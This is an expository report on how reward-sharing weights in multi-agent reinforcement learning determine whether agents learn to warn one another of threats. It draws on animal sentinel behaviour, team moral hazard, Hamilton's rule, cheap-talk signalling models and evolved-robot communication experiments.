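# How reward structure affects whether reinforcement-learning agents warn one another of threats

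## Costly warnings and the three ways of rewarding agents

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The program, or agent, acts in an environment, receives a number (the reward) that measures how well it did, and gradually shifts towards the actions that brought more reward. When several agents learn in one environment, one will sometimes detect a danger that the others have missed. Warning them may lower its own reward, and what happens to them affects its learning only if it also affects that reward. This report examines how much the structure of the reward determines whether such an agent learns to warn the others.

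In groups of meerkats, and of birds such as the southern pied babbler, one animal acts as sentinel, watching for predators from a prominent position while the rest feed. *The relative contribution of acoustic signals versus movement cues in group coordination* (Liao, Magrath and colleagues, 2024) describes how a sentinel's soft calls let the others spend more time feeding, and how an alarm call reaches even animals that are out of sight or not looking. In a simplified group of two, the sentinel sees a hawk that the forager, with its head down, does not. If the sentinel calls, the forager runs and lives. In this example, calling lowers the sentinel's payoff by 1 and raises the forager's by 4, compared with staying silent.

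A costly warning is a message or act that tells others of a danger and leaves its sender worse off than silence would, not counting any effect of others' payoffs on its reward. The comparison starts once the sentinel has seen the hawk, so it excludes the cost of keeping watch, which the sentinel has already borne whether or not it calls. *Many-eyes and sentinels in selfish and cooperative groups* (Pilgrim, Bate and colleagues, 2026) models lookout behaviour as a trade-off between detecting predators and the cost of watching. It finds that dedicated sentinels do best where that cost rises steeply at first and then flattens out, as it does where there is a vantage point.

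### From one learner to several

An agent learns a policy, a rule that maps its observations to an action or to probabilities over actions. Lazaridou and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, describe a common training rule, REINFORCE, which raises the weight of actions that led to positive reward and lowers the weight of the others. The agent does not see the right answer, so a sentinel that never happens to call does not learn what reward calling would have brought.

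Warnings are useful only under partial observation, where each agent sees some of the world and not all of it. If the forager could see the hawk, there would be nothing to tell. Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019), in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, set out the usual formal version, a partially observable Markov game. At each time step $t$, agent $i$ receives its own observation $o_t^i$ and the messages that the others sent one step earlier. It picks an action $a_t^i$ and a message $m_t^i$. The world then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and on everyone's actions, and the agent collects its own reward $r_t^i$. Training pushes its policy towards a high expected value of

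$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{\,t-1} r_t^i$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The agents learn independently: each treats the others as part of its environment and has no access to their inner workings.

Under this definition, the next state and the reward depend on the current state and the agents' actions, but not directly on their messages. Sending a warning therefore carries no penalty of its own. An experimenter who wants a penalty has to add one to the reward or make warning an action in the world, such as standing still to call instead of eating.

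### Shared, individual and mixed

Under shared reward, every agent trains on the same team reward. If that is the average payoff, a call earns the sentinel (−1 + 4) / 2 = 1.5. Under individual reward, each agent trains only on its own payoff, so the same call earns the sentinel −1. In a mixed-motive setting, the agents' rewards partly coincide and partly conflict, which is often also true under individual reward.

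Much of the research on mixed motives concerns social dilemmas. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, set three conditions for a social dilemma: the group gains whenever an agent cooperates, an agent can sometimes gain by not cooperating, and everyone prefers universal cooperation to universal refusal. The sentinel case meets these conditions if the two animals take turns on watch. Over two hawks, each animal loses 1 by calling once and avoids losing 4 by being warned once, so it ends 3 better off than if neither had called. With fixed roles the third condition fails, because the sentinel only loses by calling and would be better off if nobody called.

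Between the two extremes lies a dial. Let $p_i$ be agent $i$'s own payoff, $\bar p$ the average payoff of the group (agent $i$ included) and $s$ the reward-sharing weight, a number from 0 to 1. The training reward is

$$r_i = (1-s)\,p_i + s\,\bar p$$

Setting $s = 0$ gives individual reward and $s = 1$ gives shared reward. The sentinel's reward for calling is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 1.5 = −0.5 at $s = 0.2$ and 0.25 at $s = 0.5$, so it becomes positive somewhere between those weights.

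OpenAI used this formula to train five agents to play the team video game Dota 2. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls the weight "team spirit" and reports that it rose from 0.3 to 1.0 during training. The developers ultimately wanted full sharing, but they started with a lower weight because an agent that is rewarded for a teammate's good move gets a noisier signal about its own moves. A sentinel on shared reward has the same problem, since its reward also varies with what the forager happens to find.

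The weight has other names and is sometimes defined in reverse. Willis and colleagues use $s$ for the share of its own reward that an agent *keeps*, with the rest split equally among the other $n-1$ agents. In the notation used above, the kept share is $1 - s(n-1)/n$, so the Dota agents kept 76% of their own reward at the start and 20% at the end. *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (2020) describes reward sharing as a common way to resolve mixed-motive dilemmas and notes that experimenters had typically given every agent the same weight. A warning doesn't require every agent to share rewards. The forager runs for its own sake, so only the sentinel's weight affects whether the sentinel learns to call.

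A weight $s$ between 0 and 1 cannot express hostility, so any opposition has to come from the payoffs themselves, for instance because two foragers want the same patch of food. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) uses a wider scale, on which an agent at 1 values others' welfare as much as its own, an agent at 0 ignores it, and an agent at −1 values harm to others as much as its own welfare. The Dota agents shared reward within the team, and the training procedure also subtracted the enemy team's average reward.

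"Selfish" in this literature describes an agent's reward, not its motive. For example, *Aligning Individual and Collective Objectives in Multi-Agent Cooperation* (2024) uses a combat task in the video game StarCraft II called Selfish-MMM2. The standard version of the task divides the reward for damage to the enemy evenly among all agents. The selfish version rewards each agent for the damage it does itself and adds a penalty for elimination. Similarly, a sentinel trained on individual reward that stays silent has not decided to let the forager die, and it will learn to call if calling increases its own reward.

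### What a warning can cost

Kuspiel, Bebbington and Kingma (2026) point out in *Social environment predicts alarm calling in Eurasian magpies* that an animal that raises the alarm gives up other opportunities and draws the predator's attention to itself. Trained agents can face these disadvantages too, along with another that comes from the listener.

Sending a message or call itself puts the sender at a disadvantage. The sentinel exposes itself to the hawk by calling. In software, the designer usually imposes a penalty on sending to save bandwidth. *A Survey of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication* (Zhu, Dastani and Wang, 2022) describes one system that penalizes the overall probability of sending and another that lets only a limited number of agents use the channel at a time. Such a penalty applies to warnings as well as to unimportant messages.

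Local reward forgone is what the agent could have earned in the time it spent warning. Willis and colleagues use a game called Clean Up that has this structure without any messages. Seven agents earn 1 for each apple they pick, but apples stop growing once pollution in the river reaches 40%. An agent that goes to clean the river leaves the apples to the others. Another of their games, with five agents, is closer still to a pure warning. A red mushroom gives 1 to the agent that eats it, while a blue one gives 0.75 to each of the other four and nothing to the eater.

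The remaining cost is the loss from making rivals better informed. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, give an example from hiring. Sally knows which of two tasks is worth doing, but her prospective employer does not. If she keeps this to herself, the firm hires her as a well-paid manager and her payoff is 3. If she tells the firm, it hires her for the right task at a lower salary and her payoff is 2, even though telling took no effort. Zhu and colleagues mention a similar outcome in experiments with a system called IC3Net, where opponents eventually learned not to communicate, which kept others from exploiting them. For the sentinel, this cost is the food that the rescued forager goes on to eat. It arises only if the forager heeds the call, whereas the hawk may notice the sentinel either way.

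Whether a warning harms the caller on balance also depends on whom the threat endangers. Blumstein et al. (2024), in *Is alarm calling risky?*, found only one study that had directly measured how often predators kill callers. In that study, Sherman observed Belding's ground squirrels over more than nine years. Raptors killed 2% of the squirrels that called and 28% of those that did not, while predators on the ground killed 8% of callers and 4% of non-callers. Sherman did not assign squirrels to call or keep quiet, so differences in where they stood may account for part of either gap. Still, the figures give no reason to assume that every alarm call leaves the caller worse off, especially when the predator is a raptor.

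An animal can have a selfish reason to call when a threat endangers it too. The call may tell the predator that it has been spotted, which makes an ambush pointless. *The sentinel behaviour of Arabian babbler floaters* reports that birds living outside any group gave alarm calls at the same rate as when they had been group members, and concludes that the calls are mainly directed at the predator, with warning groupmates a secondary benefit. Kuspiel and colleagues showed wild magpies stuffed foxes, polecats and sparrowhawks, with stuffed pigeons as a control. Unlike the babblers, lone magpies rarely called. Magpies with their partner called more and approached the predator more closely, even outside the breeding season, though they reacted mainly to the ground predators and mostly treated the sparrowhawk much like the pigeon. The researchers infer that keeping a partner alive is worth the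 risk.

The same ambiguity can arise with trained agents. If the call also protects the sentinel, an agent on individual reward may learn to make it, and its calling is then no evidence about the effect of sharing reward. Experiments in which the hawk threatens only the forager are a cleaner test of reward structure, because the sentinel can then benefit from calling only if it shares the forager's payoff or the forager later helps it in return.

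### Cues, signals and cheap talk

Suppose the sentinel silently bolts for its burrow, and the forager sees this and follows. The forager has learned of the hawk, but the sentinel ran to save itself. Its flight was a cue, which is behaviour that gives away information without having been selected or trained to do so. Smaldino (2024), in *Signaling*, gives the example of an injured deer whose limp shows a wolf that it is easy prey. A signal, by contrast, is an act that selection or training has shaped because of its effect on others. Smaldino takes the distinction from the biologists Maynard Smith and Harper, who framed it in terms of evolution. He adds that individual learning is also a selective process, so the distinction can cover trained agents too.

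Movements as well as vocalizations can produce signals. Liao and colleagues class the whistle of the crested pigeon's modified wing feathers, which sets off flight in foraging flocks, as an alarm signal. Whether an agent's output is a signal therefore depends on how it came about, not on its form. To judge this, experimenters need a selfish baseline of agents with the same bodies, channel and task but trained on individual reward.

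In Smaldino's account, the signaller must benefit. A trained agent's costly warning can meet this condition because the agent can gain training reward even as it loses payoff. When $s$ is 0.5, the call lowers the sentinel's own payoff by 1 but raises its training reward by 0.25, and the training reward is what shapes its policy. A costly warning also differs from what economists and biologists call costly signalling, in which the cost keeps senders honest. A peacock's tail, for example, is informative because a weak bird could not carry it. The cost of an alarm call need not keep callers honest and may simply be an obstacle to calling.

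Farrell and Rabin define cheap talk as "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable messages". A sentinel that can report a hawk over a free radio channel, whether or not there is one, is engaged in cheap talk, but a sentinel whose shout exposes it to the hawk is not. Farrell and Rabin use "costless" to mean that a message has no direct effect on payoffs, though it may still change them through the listener's response. Sally's disclosure to the firm, for example, was cheap talk but left her worse off. A message can therefore be both cheap talk and a costly warning if it harms the sender only through what the listener does with the information.

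### Evidence about food, targets and bargains

Few experiments combine a threat, a sender that can see it and loses something by warning others, and a reward structure that the experimenter varies. Much of the evidence concerns other kinds of information. In the representative studies that Lazaridou and Baroni review, the agents share their reward completely and exchange messages about photographs, or about which tool suits which fruit. In one well-known game, the sender sees two pictures, one marked as the target, and sends a single symbol, and both agents are rewarded if the receiver picks the target. Lazaridou and Baroni also cite work in which self-interested agents negotiate. Eccles and colleagues had agents add up handwritten digits and search for treasure.

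Some of these results should carry over to threats, because a learning algorithm receives only numbers, and avoiding a loss of 4 improves the total as much as gaining 4. If agents on individual reward withhold useful information whenever sharing it lowers their payoff, there is no obvious reason they would treat information about predators differently. However, agents compete for food, so one that reveals an apple may lose it, whereas they often don't compete for safety. The fact that agents hide food is therefore weak evidence that they would keep quiet about a predator. The picture games mislead in the opposite direction. They reward a good message in every round, while predators may be rare and the reward for a successful warning is a death that did not happen. Agents that quickly learn to name a picture might therefore still take very long to learn to warn of a hawk.

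## When a warning pays the agent that gives it

Suppose that the sentinel has seen the hawk, that calling costs it $c$, and that the forager will lose $L$ unless it hears the call. The group has $n$ agents, and only the forager is in danger. Calling then changes the sentinel's own payoff by $-c$ and the group's average payoff by $(L-c)/n$. With reward-sharing weight $s$, the sentinel's training reward changes by

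$$(1-s)(-c) + s\,\frac{L-c}{n}$$

which is positive when

$$s > \frac{nc}{(n-1)c + L}$$

For $c = 1$ and $L = 5$, the threshold is 2/6, or 1/3, in a group of two and 10/14, or about 0.71, in a group of ten. It rises with group size because averaging divides the forager's gain by $n$, while the sentinel still bears at least $1-s$ of the cost. At $s = 1$, group size has no effect, and calling increases the sentinel's reward whenever $L$ exceeds $c$. At $s = 0.5$, the loss must exceed $n+1$ times the cost. The five Dota agents started at a weight of 0.3, at which warning one teammate would have increased the caller's reward only if it prevented a loss more than about 12.7 times the cost.

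Much of this depends on two details of the set-up. If the hawk threatens all $n-1$ other agents, a single call saves $(n-1)L$ and the threshold falls as the group grows. And if the designer shares the group's *total* payoff instead of its average, the condition for warning one listener shrinks to $s > c/L$, whatever the size of the group. The thresholds for $c = 1$ and $L = 5$ are:

| Agents | One listener in danger | All other agents in danger | One listener in danger, total payoff shared |
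|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.17 | 0.20 |

If an experiment holds $s$ fixed and warnings disappear in larger teams, the only cause may therefore be the division by $n$.

The calculation also assumes that the forager always heeds the call. If the call makes it flee only with probability $q$, the expected saving is $qL$. At $q = 0.5$ the two-agent threshold rises from 0.33 to 0.57. At $q = 0.2$ or below, no weight is high enough, because the expected saving no longer exceeds the cost.

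The sentinel may itself benefit if the forager survives, as the magpies that called for their partners probably did. Let $g$ be the sentinel's own gain if the forager lives. On individual reward, calling now changes the sentinel's reward by $g - c$, so calling raises that reward when $g > c$. At other weights, $c - g$ replaces $c$ in the formula. With $g = 0.5$, the threshold drops to 0.18 for two agents and 0.53 for ten. If the forager is a rival, $g$ is negative. For example, if the rescued forager goes on to eat 2 units of food that the sentinel would otherwise have had, $g = -2$ and the thresholds are 0.75 and 0.94.

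A gain of this kind usually arrives late, so the discount factor shrinks it. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a benefit 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its full value, so $g$ would have to be about 2.7 times $c$ before an agent trained on individual reward learned to call. Such an agent can fail to warn even when warning would benefit it in the long run.

### Holmström's teams

Economists know this problem from work on pay. In 1982 Bengt Holmström asked how to pay a team when nobody can see how hard each member works and pay can depend only on the team's output. His main theorem is that if the members divide the whole output among themselves, no way of dividing it makes the best level of effort an equilibrium, which is a set of strategies from which no agent can gain by changing its own strategy alone. Border (2004) gives the full proof in *Moral hazard in teams*, lecture notes named after Holmström's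 paper.

Extra effort is worthwhile for the team as long as the added output outweighs the burden on the worker. A self-interested worker will put in exactly that much effort only if it receives the whole of each extra unit of output, but the team cannot give the whole unit to every member. Pay rules with sudden jumps do not solve this problem. Since nobody can tell who slacked, everyone's pay must fall after a small drop in output by enough to deter each of them, and Border shows that these cuts add up to more than the lost output.

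Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, which tests the idea on language models, writes the conflict as two inequalities:

$$\frac{\partial Y}{\partial e_i} > c_i'(e_i) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \alpha_i\,\frac{\partial Y}{\partial e_i} < c_i'(e_i)$$

Here $Y$ is the team's output, $e_i$ is agent $i$'s effort, $c_i'$ is the cost of a little more effort, and $\alpha_i$ is the agent's share of the output. For a single act such as a call, the two conditions become $L > c$ and $\alpha L < c$, where $L$ is the loss the call saves the team and $c$ is the call's cost to the sentinel. In a team of ten with equal shares, a call that saves the team 5 brings the sentinel 0.5 and costs it 1.

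The parallel is incomplete because Holmström's workers share the output, but each bears its own effort alone. Agents on shared reward also share the penalty for sending a warning, as long as the designer includes it in the payoff being averaged, so full sharing produces warnings in a team of any size. If the designer instead shares the team's payoff and then deducts the penalty from the sender alone, the agents face the same problem as Holmström's workers. The condition for warning becomes $s > nc/L$, where the threshold is 0.4 for two agents and 2 for ten. Since $s$ cannot exceed 1, the sentinel in the larger team stays silent, although a paper might well describe its reward as fully shared. Interpreting an experiment that penalizes messages therefore requires knowing whether the team shares the penalty or the sender bears it alone.

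Designers of training environments also have remedies that employers lack. In a simulation they can usually see who called and reward the call itself, and they have no budget to balance. Border describes a scheme in which each worker gets a bonus that more than compensates for its effort if the team reaches the best level of output, and nothing otherwise. That makes full effort an equilibrium, but only because the scheme never pays out everything the team produces. Training rewards are just numbers, so withholding them wastes nothing. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, notes that remedies of this kind do not generally work when the workers dislike risk. This objection applies less to standard reinforcement learning, which maximizes expected reward without regard to its spread.

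### Hamilton's relatives

Biologists have a closer parallel. The rule that W. D. Hamilton published in 1964 gives the condition under which natural selection favours a costly act that helps a relative. In the notation used here it is

$$rL > c$$

where $r$, the relatedness, is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for first cousins, and where costs and benefits count in offspring. With $c = 1$ and $L = 5$, selection favours calling for a sibling and not for a cousin.

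This condition is the same as for agents that share the group's total payoff, with $r$ in place of $s$. If agents share the group's average payoff instead, the weight equivalent to $r$ is $nr/(1+(n-1)r)$. To make an agent as ready to warn as a full sibling would be, the designer then needs a weight of 0.67 in a group of two and 0.91 in a group of ten.

The mechanisms differ, however. A gene for calling spreads because the relatives saved by the call may carry copies of it. Ordinary reinforcement learning has no such process. The difference matters when all agents run copies of one network, which is common practice. Natural selection would favour calling among clones whenever $L > c$, since their relatedness is 1. Policy-gradient training on individual reward credits each call only with the caller's own reward, so the shared network learns to stay silent. Identical agents are kin in Hamilton's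 sense only if the reward or the selection procedure makes them so. Relatedness also depends on ancestry, whereas a designer can change $s$ halfway through training, as OpenAI did.

### How much a biased sender can convey

So far, the sender has only chosen whether to call, and a call has always meant that a hawk was present. But a sender that gains from calling may also gain from calling when there is no hawk, or from exaggerating the threat. Reward sharing affects this problem by changing how much the two agents disagree about what the listener should do. The problem exists even when sending a message doesn't reduce the sender's reward.

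The standard model comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). In its simplest version, the danger $\omega$ is a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The sender sees $\omega$ and sends a message that has no direct effect on either agent's reward. The listener then chooses a response $a$, such as how far to retreat. The listener does best when $a = \omega$, the sender does best when $a = \omega + b$, and each agent's loss is the square of the distance between $a$ and its best point. The bias $b$ is positive if the sender always wants a stronger response than the listener does.

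Exact reporting cannot be stable here. If the forager believed exact reports, the sentinel would report $\omega + b$ and get precisely the response it wanted. The forager would learn to subtract $b$, the sentinel would gain by adding more, and so on. A small number of grades, such as "minor" and "serious", can be stable, because a sentinel that wants to exaggerate a little can only do so by jumping to the next grade, which usually overshoots the response it wants.

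With two grades and a cutoff at $t$, the forager responds to each message with the middle of its range: $t/2$ for "minor" and $(1+t)/2$ for "serious". A sentinel that sees a danger of exactly $t$ must be indifferent between the messages, so its ideal response, $t + b$, must lie halfway between those two:

$$t + b = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{t}{2} + \tfrac{1+t}{2}\right) \quad\Rightarrow\quad t = \tfrac{1}{2} - 2b$$

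For $b = 0.1$, the cutoff is 0.3, and the responses to "minor" and "serious" are 0.15 and 0.65. A sentinel that sees a danger of 0.2 wants a response of 0.3. The response to "minor" is 0.15 too low and the response to "serious" is 0.35 too high, so the sentinel has no reason to exaggerate. "Serious" still covers 70% of cases.

With more grades, each has to be $4b$ wider than the one below it. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, give the width of the lowest of $N$ grades as

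$$\frac{1 - 2bN(N-1)}{N}$$

This must be positive, so $N$ grades are possible only if $2N(N-1)b < 1$. For $b = 0.1$ and $N = 3$ the left side is 1.2, which rules out a third grade. According to *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026), $b$ must be below 1/4 for two grades, 1/12 for three and 1/24 for four. The original paper gave a proof that such graded equilibria exist for a much wider class of payoffs. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, found mistakes in that proof and supplied a correct one, so the theorem still holds.

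At $b = 1/4$ the cutoff reaches 0 and the sentinel's messages convey no information. A sentinel that sees no danger wants the forager to respond with 0.25. The forager would respond with 0 if it believed the sentinel, and with 0.5, the middle of the range, if it knew nothing. Both responses are equally far from 0.25. With any larger bias, even this sentinel would rather leave the forager ignorant than reassure it, and if no sentinel is willing to send a reassuring message, an alarming one carries no information.

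The sender is worse off because of its own bias. For payoffs of this form, Wolitzky (2024) shows in *Lecture 4* that the listener's expected loss is the uncertainty (variance) that remains after the message, and that the sender's is the same amount plus $b^2$. At $b = 0.1$, the forager loses about 0.083 on average with no information and 0.031 with two grades, while the sentinel loses 0.093 and 0.041. If the sentinel could bind itself to report exactly, it would lose only 0.01, but it has no way to make the forager believe that its reports are exact.

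Reward sharing reduces the bias. If two agents' own payoffs put their ideal responses $\beta$ apart and both train with weight $s$, each one's ideal point moves towards the other's, leaving a bias of $b = (1-s)\beta$. With $\beta = 0.3$, no information passes when each agent trains only on its own reward. Two grades become possible once $s$ exceeds 1/6, three once it exceeds 0.72, and exact reports at $s = 1$. If only the sender shares, the bias falls more slowly, as $(1-s/2)\beta$, and is still 0.15 at $s = 1$, which limits the pair to two grades. The listener's weight therefore matters here too, unlike in the choice of whether to call.

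### False alarms

The bias does the most damage when the sentinel gains from the forager fleeing, whether or not there is a hawk. Suppose a hawk is present one time in ten. The forager loses 1 unit of food if it flees and 5 if it stays when there is a hawk, so fleeing is worthwhile only if the probability of a hawk is above 1/5. The sentinel loses nothing by calling, and it picks up half a unit of the food the forager abandons.

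Under individual reward, the sentinel gains 0.5 each time the forager flees, so it has a reason to call every time. If it does, a call leaves the probability of a hawk at 1/10, and the forager's best response is to ignore all calls, including the true alarms. Sobel (2007), in *Signaling Games*, gives the general principle: free messages can convey information only if senders with different information want different responses. The sentinel wants the forager to flee whether or not there is a hawk, so its calls cannot convey danger, just as a job applicant who always wants a higher wage cannot convey ability by simply asserting it.

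This exposes an ambiguity in the private gain $g$, which could come from the forager's survival or from its flight. A sentinel that gains from the forager's survival benefits only from true alarms, because without a hawk the forager would have survived anyway, while one that gains from its flight benefits equally from true and false alarms. On individual reward, both will call if the gain exceeds $c$, but the forager has reason to listen only to the sentinel that gains from its survival. To tell the two apart, an experimenter has to count calls made when no hawk is present as well as those made when one is.

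Sharing reward can remove the incentive to give false alarms. In the two-agent example, a false alarm changes the sentinel's training reward by $0.5(1-s) - 0.25s$, which is negative when the weight $s$ is above 2/3. The sentinel then gains if the forager flees when there is a hawk and loses if it flees when there is none, so the sentinel's call can be informative. Sharing would help less if the forager lost exactly what the sentinel gained, because a false alarm would then leave the average payoff unchanged and would still raise the sentinel's training reward at every weight below 1.

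A penalty for calling can also make calls more trustworthy, even though it discourages true warnings. At $s = 0.5$, a false alarm adds 0.125 to the sentinel's reward if there is no penalty. With a penalty of 1, a false alarm subtracts 0.625, while a true one still adds 0.625. On individual reward, the same penalty stops both true and false alarms, because the sentinel gets 0.5 from a flight either way.

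Some environments offer other protections against lying. Sobel considers senders that can present or withhold evidence but cannot lie. If a sentinel wants the forager to flee and can point out a real hawk but cannot fake one, it will point out every hawk it sees, so the forager can take the absence of proof as a sign of safety. This remedy is rarely available in multi-agent learning, where most channels carry arbitrary symbols. Wolitzky describes a receiver that hears from two senders and, whenever they disagree, takes an action that both dislike, so neither gains by lying while the other tells the truth. A forager with two sentinels could deter lying in the same way if it had such an action, though Wolitzky notes that one need not exist.

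### Babbling

A sender and a listener can end up in a bad equilibrium even when their interests are identical. If the sentinel's calls are unrelated to the presence of hawks, the forager does best to ignore them, and as long as the forager ignores every call, the sentinel gains nothing by making them informative. Economists call this a babbling equilibrium, and every game in which messages don't directly affect rewards has one. When each call lowers the sentinel's reward by $c$, the sentinel in this equilibrium stays silent, because an ignored call brings no benefit to offset the loss.

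Under shared reward, an equilibrium in which the sentinel reveals everything exists alongside the babbling one. Crawford and Sobel showed, under some further assumptions, that before the sender learns the state, both sides do best in the equilibrium with the most grades, and economists usually assume that the players will find it. Wolitzky discusses one justification, a test that an equilibrium passes only if the sender that sees the least danger could not gain by proving it. Babbling fails this test at $b = 0.1$. A sentinel that sees no danger wants a response of 0.1 and gets 0.5, whereas proof would get it 0, which is much closer. The equilibrium with two grades passes because the same sentinel gets 0.15, which is closer to 0.1 than 0 is.

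But that argument works only if the listener can already understand "there is no danger." Lazaridou and Baroni point out that the symbols agents exchange have no meaning at the start of training, so a newly initialized sentinel has no phrase that could persuade the forager to leave the babbling equilibrium.

### What equilibrium leaves open

Even when an equilibrium exists, training may not end there. In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) distinguishes game theory, which specifies what a rational outcome is, from reinforcement learning, which specifies a procedure that might reach one. Independent learners treat the other agents as part of the environment, which is sound only while those agents stay fixed, but during training they are learning too.

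Senders can even reveal more than any equilibrium allows. Hasani Balyani and colleagues had eight language models play the sender in the game with grades. The state was an abstract number, with no threat involved, and sending a message carried no penalty. At $b = 0.12$ the best equilibrium has two grades and conveys 18% of the available information. The models conveyed about 82%, excluding one whose messages too often broke the required format. Most reported the true number plus their bias, which a receiver can subtract. The models could already use language, and the researchers did not train them on the game's payoffs, so the result does not show what reward would teach a sender over many rounds. It does show that a conflict of interest need not make messages vague straight away. The researchers also cite laboratory studies in which people frequently reveal more than the theory allows.

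Agents can also learn the worse of two equilibria. Garrido-Merchán notes that noisy independent learners can end up in the risk-dominant equilibrium, roughly the one that is safer for agents unsure of each other, even if another gives everyone a higher reward. Suppose a forager that relies on a sentinel gains 2 if the sentinel warns it and loses 5 if it doesn't, while a forager that looks out for itself gets 0. If a warning is as likely as not, relying on the sentinel yields −1.5 on average, so the forager does better to look out for itself. If the forager ignores its calls, the sentinel has no reason to make them.

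With a fully shared reward, no agent has a motive to mislead, but agents can still stay silent even when the reward favours warning. In the two-agent case with $c = 1$ and $L = 5$, calling raises the shared reward only if it makes the forager flee more than 20% of the time. An untrained forager is no more likely to flee after a call than after silence, so each early call lowers the average payoff by 0.5 and training makes calls rarer. The forager then has fewer chances to learn what a call means. Whether the agents learn to warn depends on how often the sentinel happens to call at a real hawk while the forager happens to run, and the equilibrium conditions don't include this.

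## Robots evolved under individual and group selection

Some of the clearest experiments on who has to benefit before signalling appears use artificial evolution instead of reinforcement learning. Researchers breed simulated robots or software creatures over hundreds of generations. The first generation has random controllers, so like an untrained sentinel and forager, it has no meaningful signals. The experimenter chooses whose success decides which robots reproduce, which is much like choosing a reward.

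### Selection as a form of reward

Each robot has a genome, a string of numbers that sets the connections in its neural network. The experimenter scores the robots on a task and uses the scores to select genomes for the next generation, with some recombination and mutation. Under individual selection, the experimenter keeps the robots with the highest individual scores, so a genome spreads by helping the robot that carries it, as under individual reward. Group selection resembles shared reward because the experimenter keeps every member of the colonies with the highest average scores, so a robot's genome spreads when its colony does well, even if that robot did badly.

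For evolved robots, relatedness takes the place of the reward-sharing weight, as it does in Hamilton's rule. Experimenters can set relatedness by choosing how many members of a colony are clones. Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, found that altruism among simulated foraging robots depended on relatedness and on the costs and benefits of helping. Cazenille, Toquebiau and colleagues (2025), in *Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots*, treat relatedness and the agreement between a robot's own interest and the group's as separate dimensions, and argue that a high value on one can partly make up for a low value on the other.

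The analogy between evolution and reinforcement learning has limits. Reinforcement learning adjusts the probabilities of particular actions, whereas evolution gives a genome one score for a robot's whole life, so a well-timed warning affects selection only by changing that score. Selection also tends to depend on rank. If the top fifth of robots reproduce, a robot just below the cut-off leaves no descendants, and one far above it gains nothing from a higher score. Clones under individual selection have no close counterpart in ordinary reinforcement learning, because copies of one network that train on individual reward do not benefit from one another's success as kin do.

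### Ten robots, food and poison

Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007), in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, put ten robots in an arena three metres square, with a food source and a poison source near opposite corners. Both gave off the same red light, and a robot could tell them apart only by driving onto the grey or black paper underneath. Over ten one-minute trials, it gained a point for every 50 milliseconds on the food and lost one for every 50 milliseconds on the poison. Each robot also had a ring that could light up blue, which the other robots' cameras could see. Lighting it did not lower the robot's score. The controller had 30 connections running directly from ten inputs to three outputs, two for the tracks and one for the light.

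The researchers crossed two levels of selection with two levels of relatedness. From 100 colonies of ten robots, they selected either the best 200 robots or all the robots in the best 20 colonies. They then formed new colonies from either ten clones or ten robots assigned at random. They ran each of the four combinations 20 times for 500 generations, starting each run from new random genomes, and ran matching controls with the blue lights disabled. They also loaded evolved genomes into physical robots, which behaved as the simulated ones had.

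The treatments differed in foraging performance even without lights, so each is compared with its own control to isolate the effect of signalling. Clones under colony selection foraged best, and unrelated robots under colony selection foraged worst. Floreano and colleagues attributed these differences to how efficiently selection worked. The poor result for unrelated robots looks like the noisy credit problem that led OpenAI to start its Dota agents with a low weight on team reward. Whether a robot's genome survives depends largely on how the nine other robots in its colony perform.

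| Colony | Selection on | Closest training set-up | Foraging compared with lights disabled | Time robots on the poison spent signalling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clones | Colony | Shared reward, one network | Better | 82.3% |
| Clones | Individual | None in ordinary reinforcement learning | Better | 18.3% |
| Unrelated | Colony | Shared reward, separate networks | Better | 24.0% |
| Unrelated | Individual | Individual reward, separate networks | Worse | – |

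The percentages in the last column cover only the runs in which the robots settled on signalling near poison. *The Evolution of Communication in Robot Societies* (Mitri, 2009), a doctoral thesis on the same experiment, gives improvements of 7.1% to 16.7% for the third-to-last row and the rows next to it.

Among clones under colony selection, robots evolved to emit blue light near the food in 12 of the 20 runs and near the poison in the other 8. They approached blue light in all 12 food-signalling runs and avoided it in 7 of the 8 poison-signalling runs. Those 7 runs are the closest this experiment came to robots warning one another of a threat. Robots did some signalling at the poison with either clones or colony selection alone, but signalled there reliably only with both.

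### Why food signals did better

Among clones under colony selection, colonies that signalled food scored about 30% higher than those that signalled poison. Floreano and colleagues suggest that this is because a robot can keep signalling for as long as it feeds, and because its blue light remains visible when the crowd around the food blocks the food's red light. A robot on the poison loses 20 points a second, so it does best to leave. It then soon loses the input it needs to signal poison, which decays by 5% every 50 milliseconds and falls to about a third of its value after one second.

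Nevertheless, none of the eight poison-signalling runs switched to food signals in the last 200 generations, because a robot that lit up at the food would have repelled its companions, and one that approached blue light would have driven towards the poison. These robots had identical interests but had settled in the worse of two equilibria. In the intermediate treatments, where poison signals were weaker, four runs switched, three of them among clones under individual selection. In the 12 food-signalling runs, the robots could not also warn of poison, regardless of incentive, because they had only one light and it already attracted others to food.

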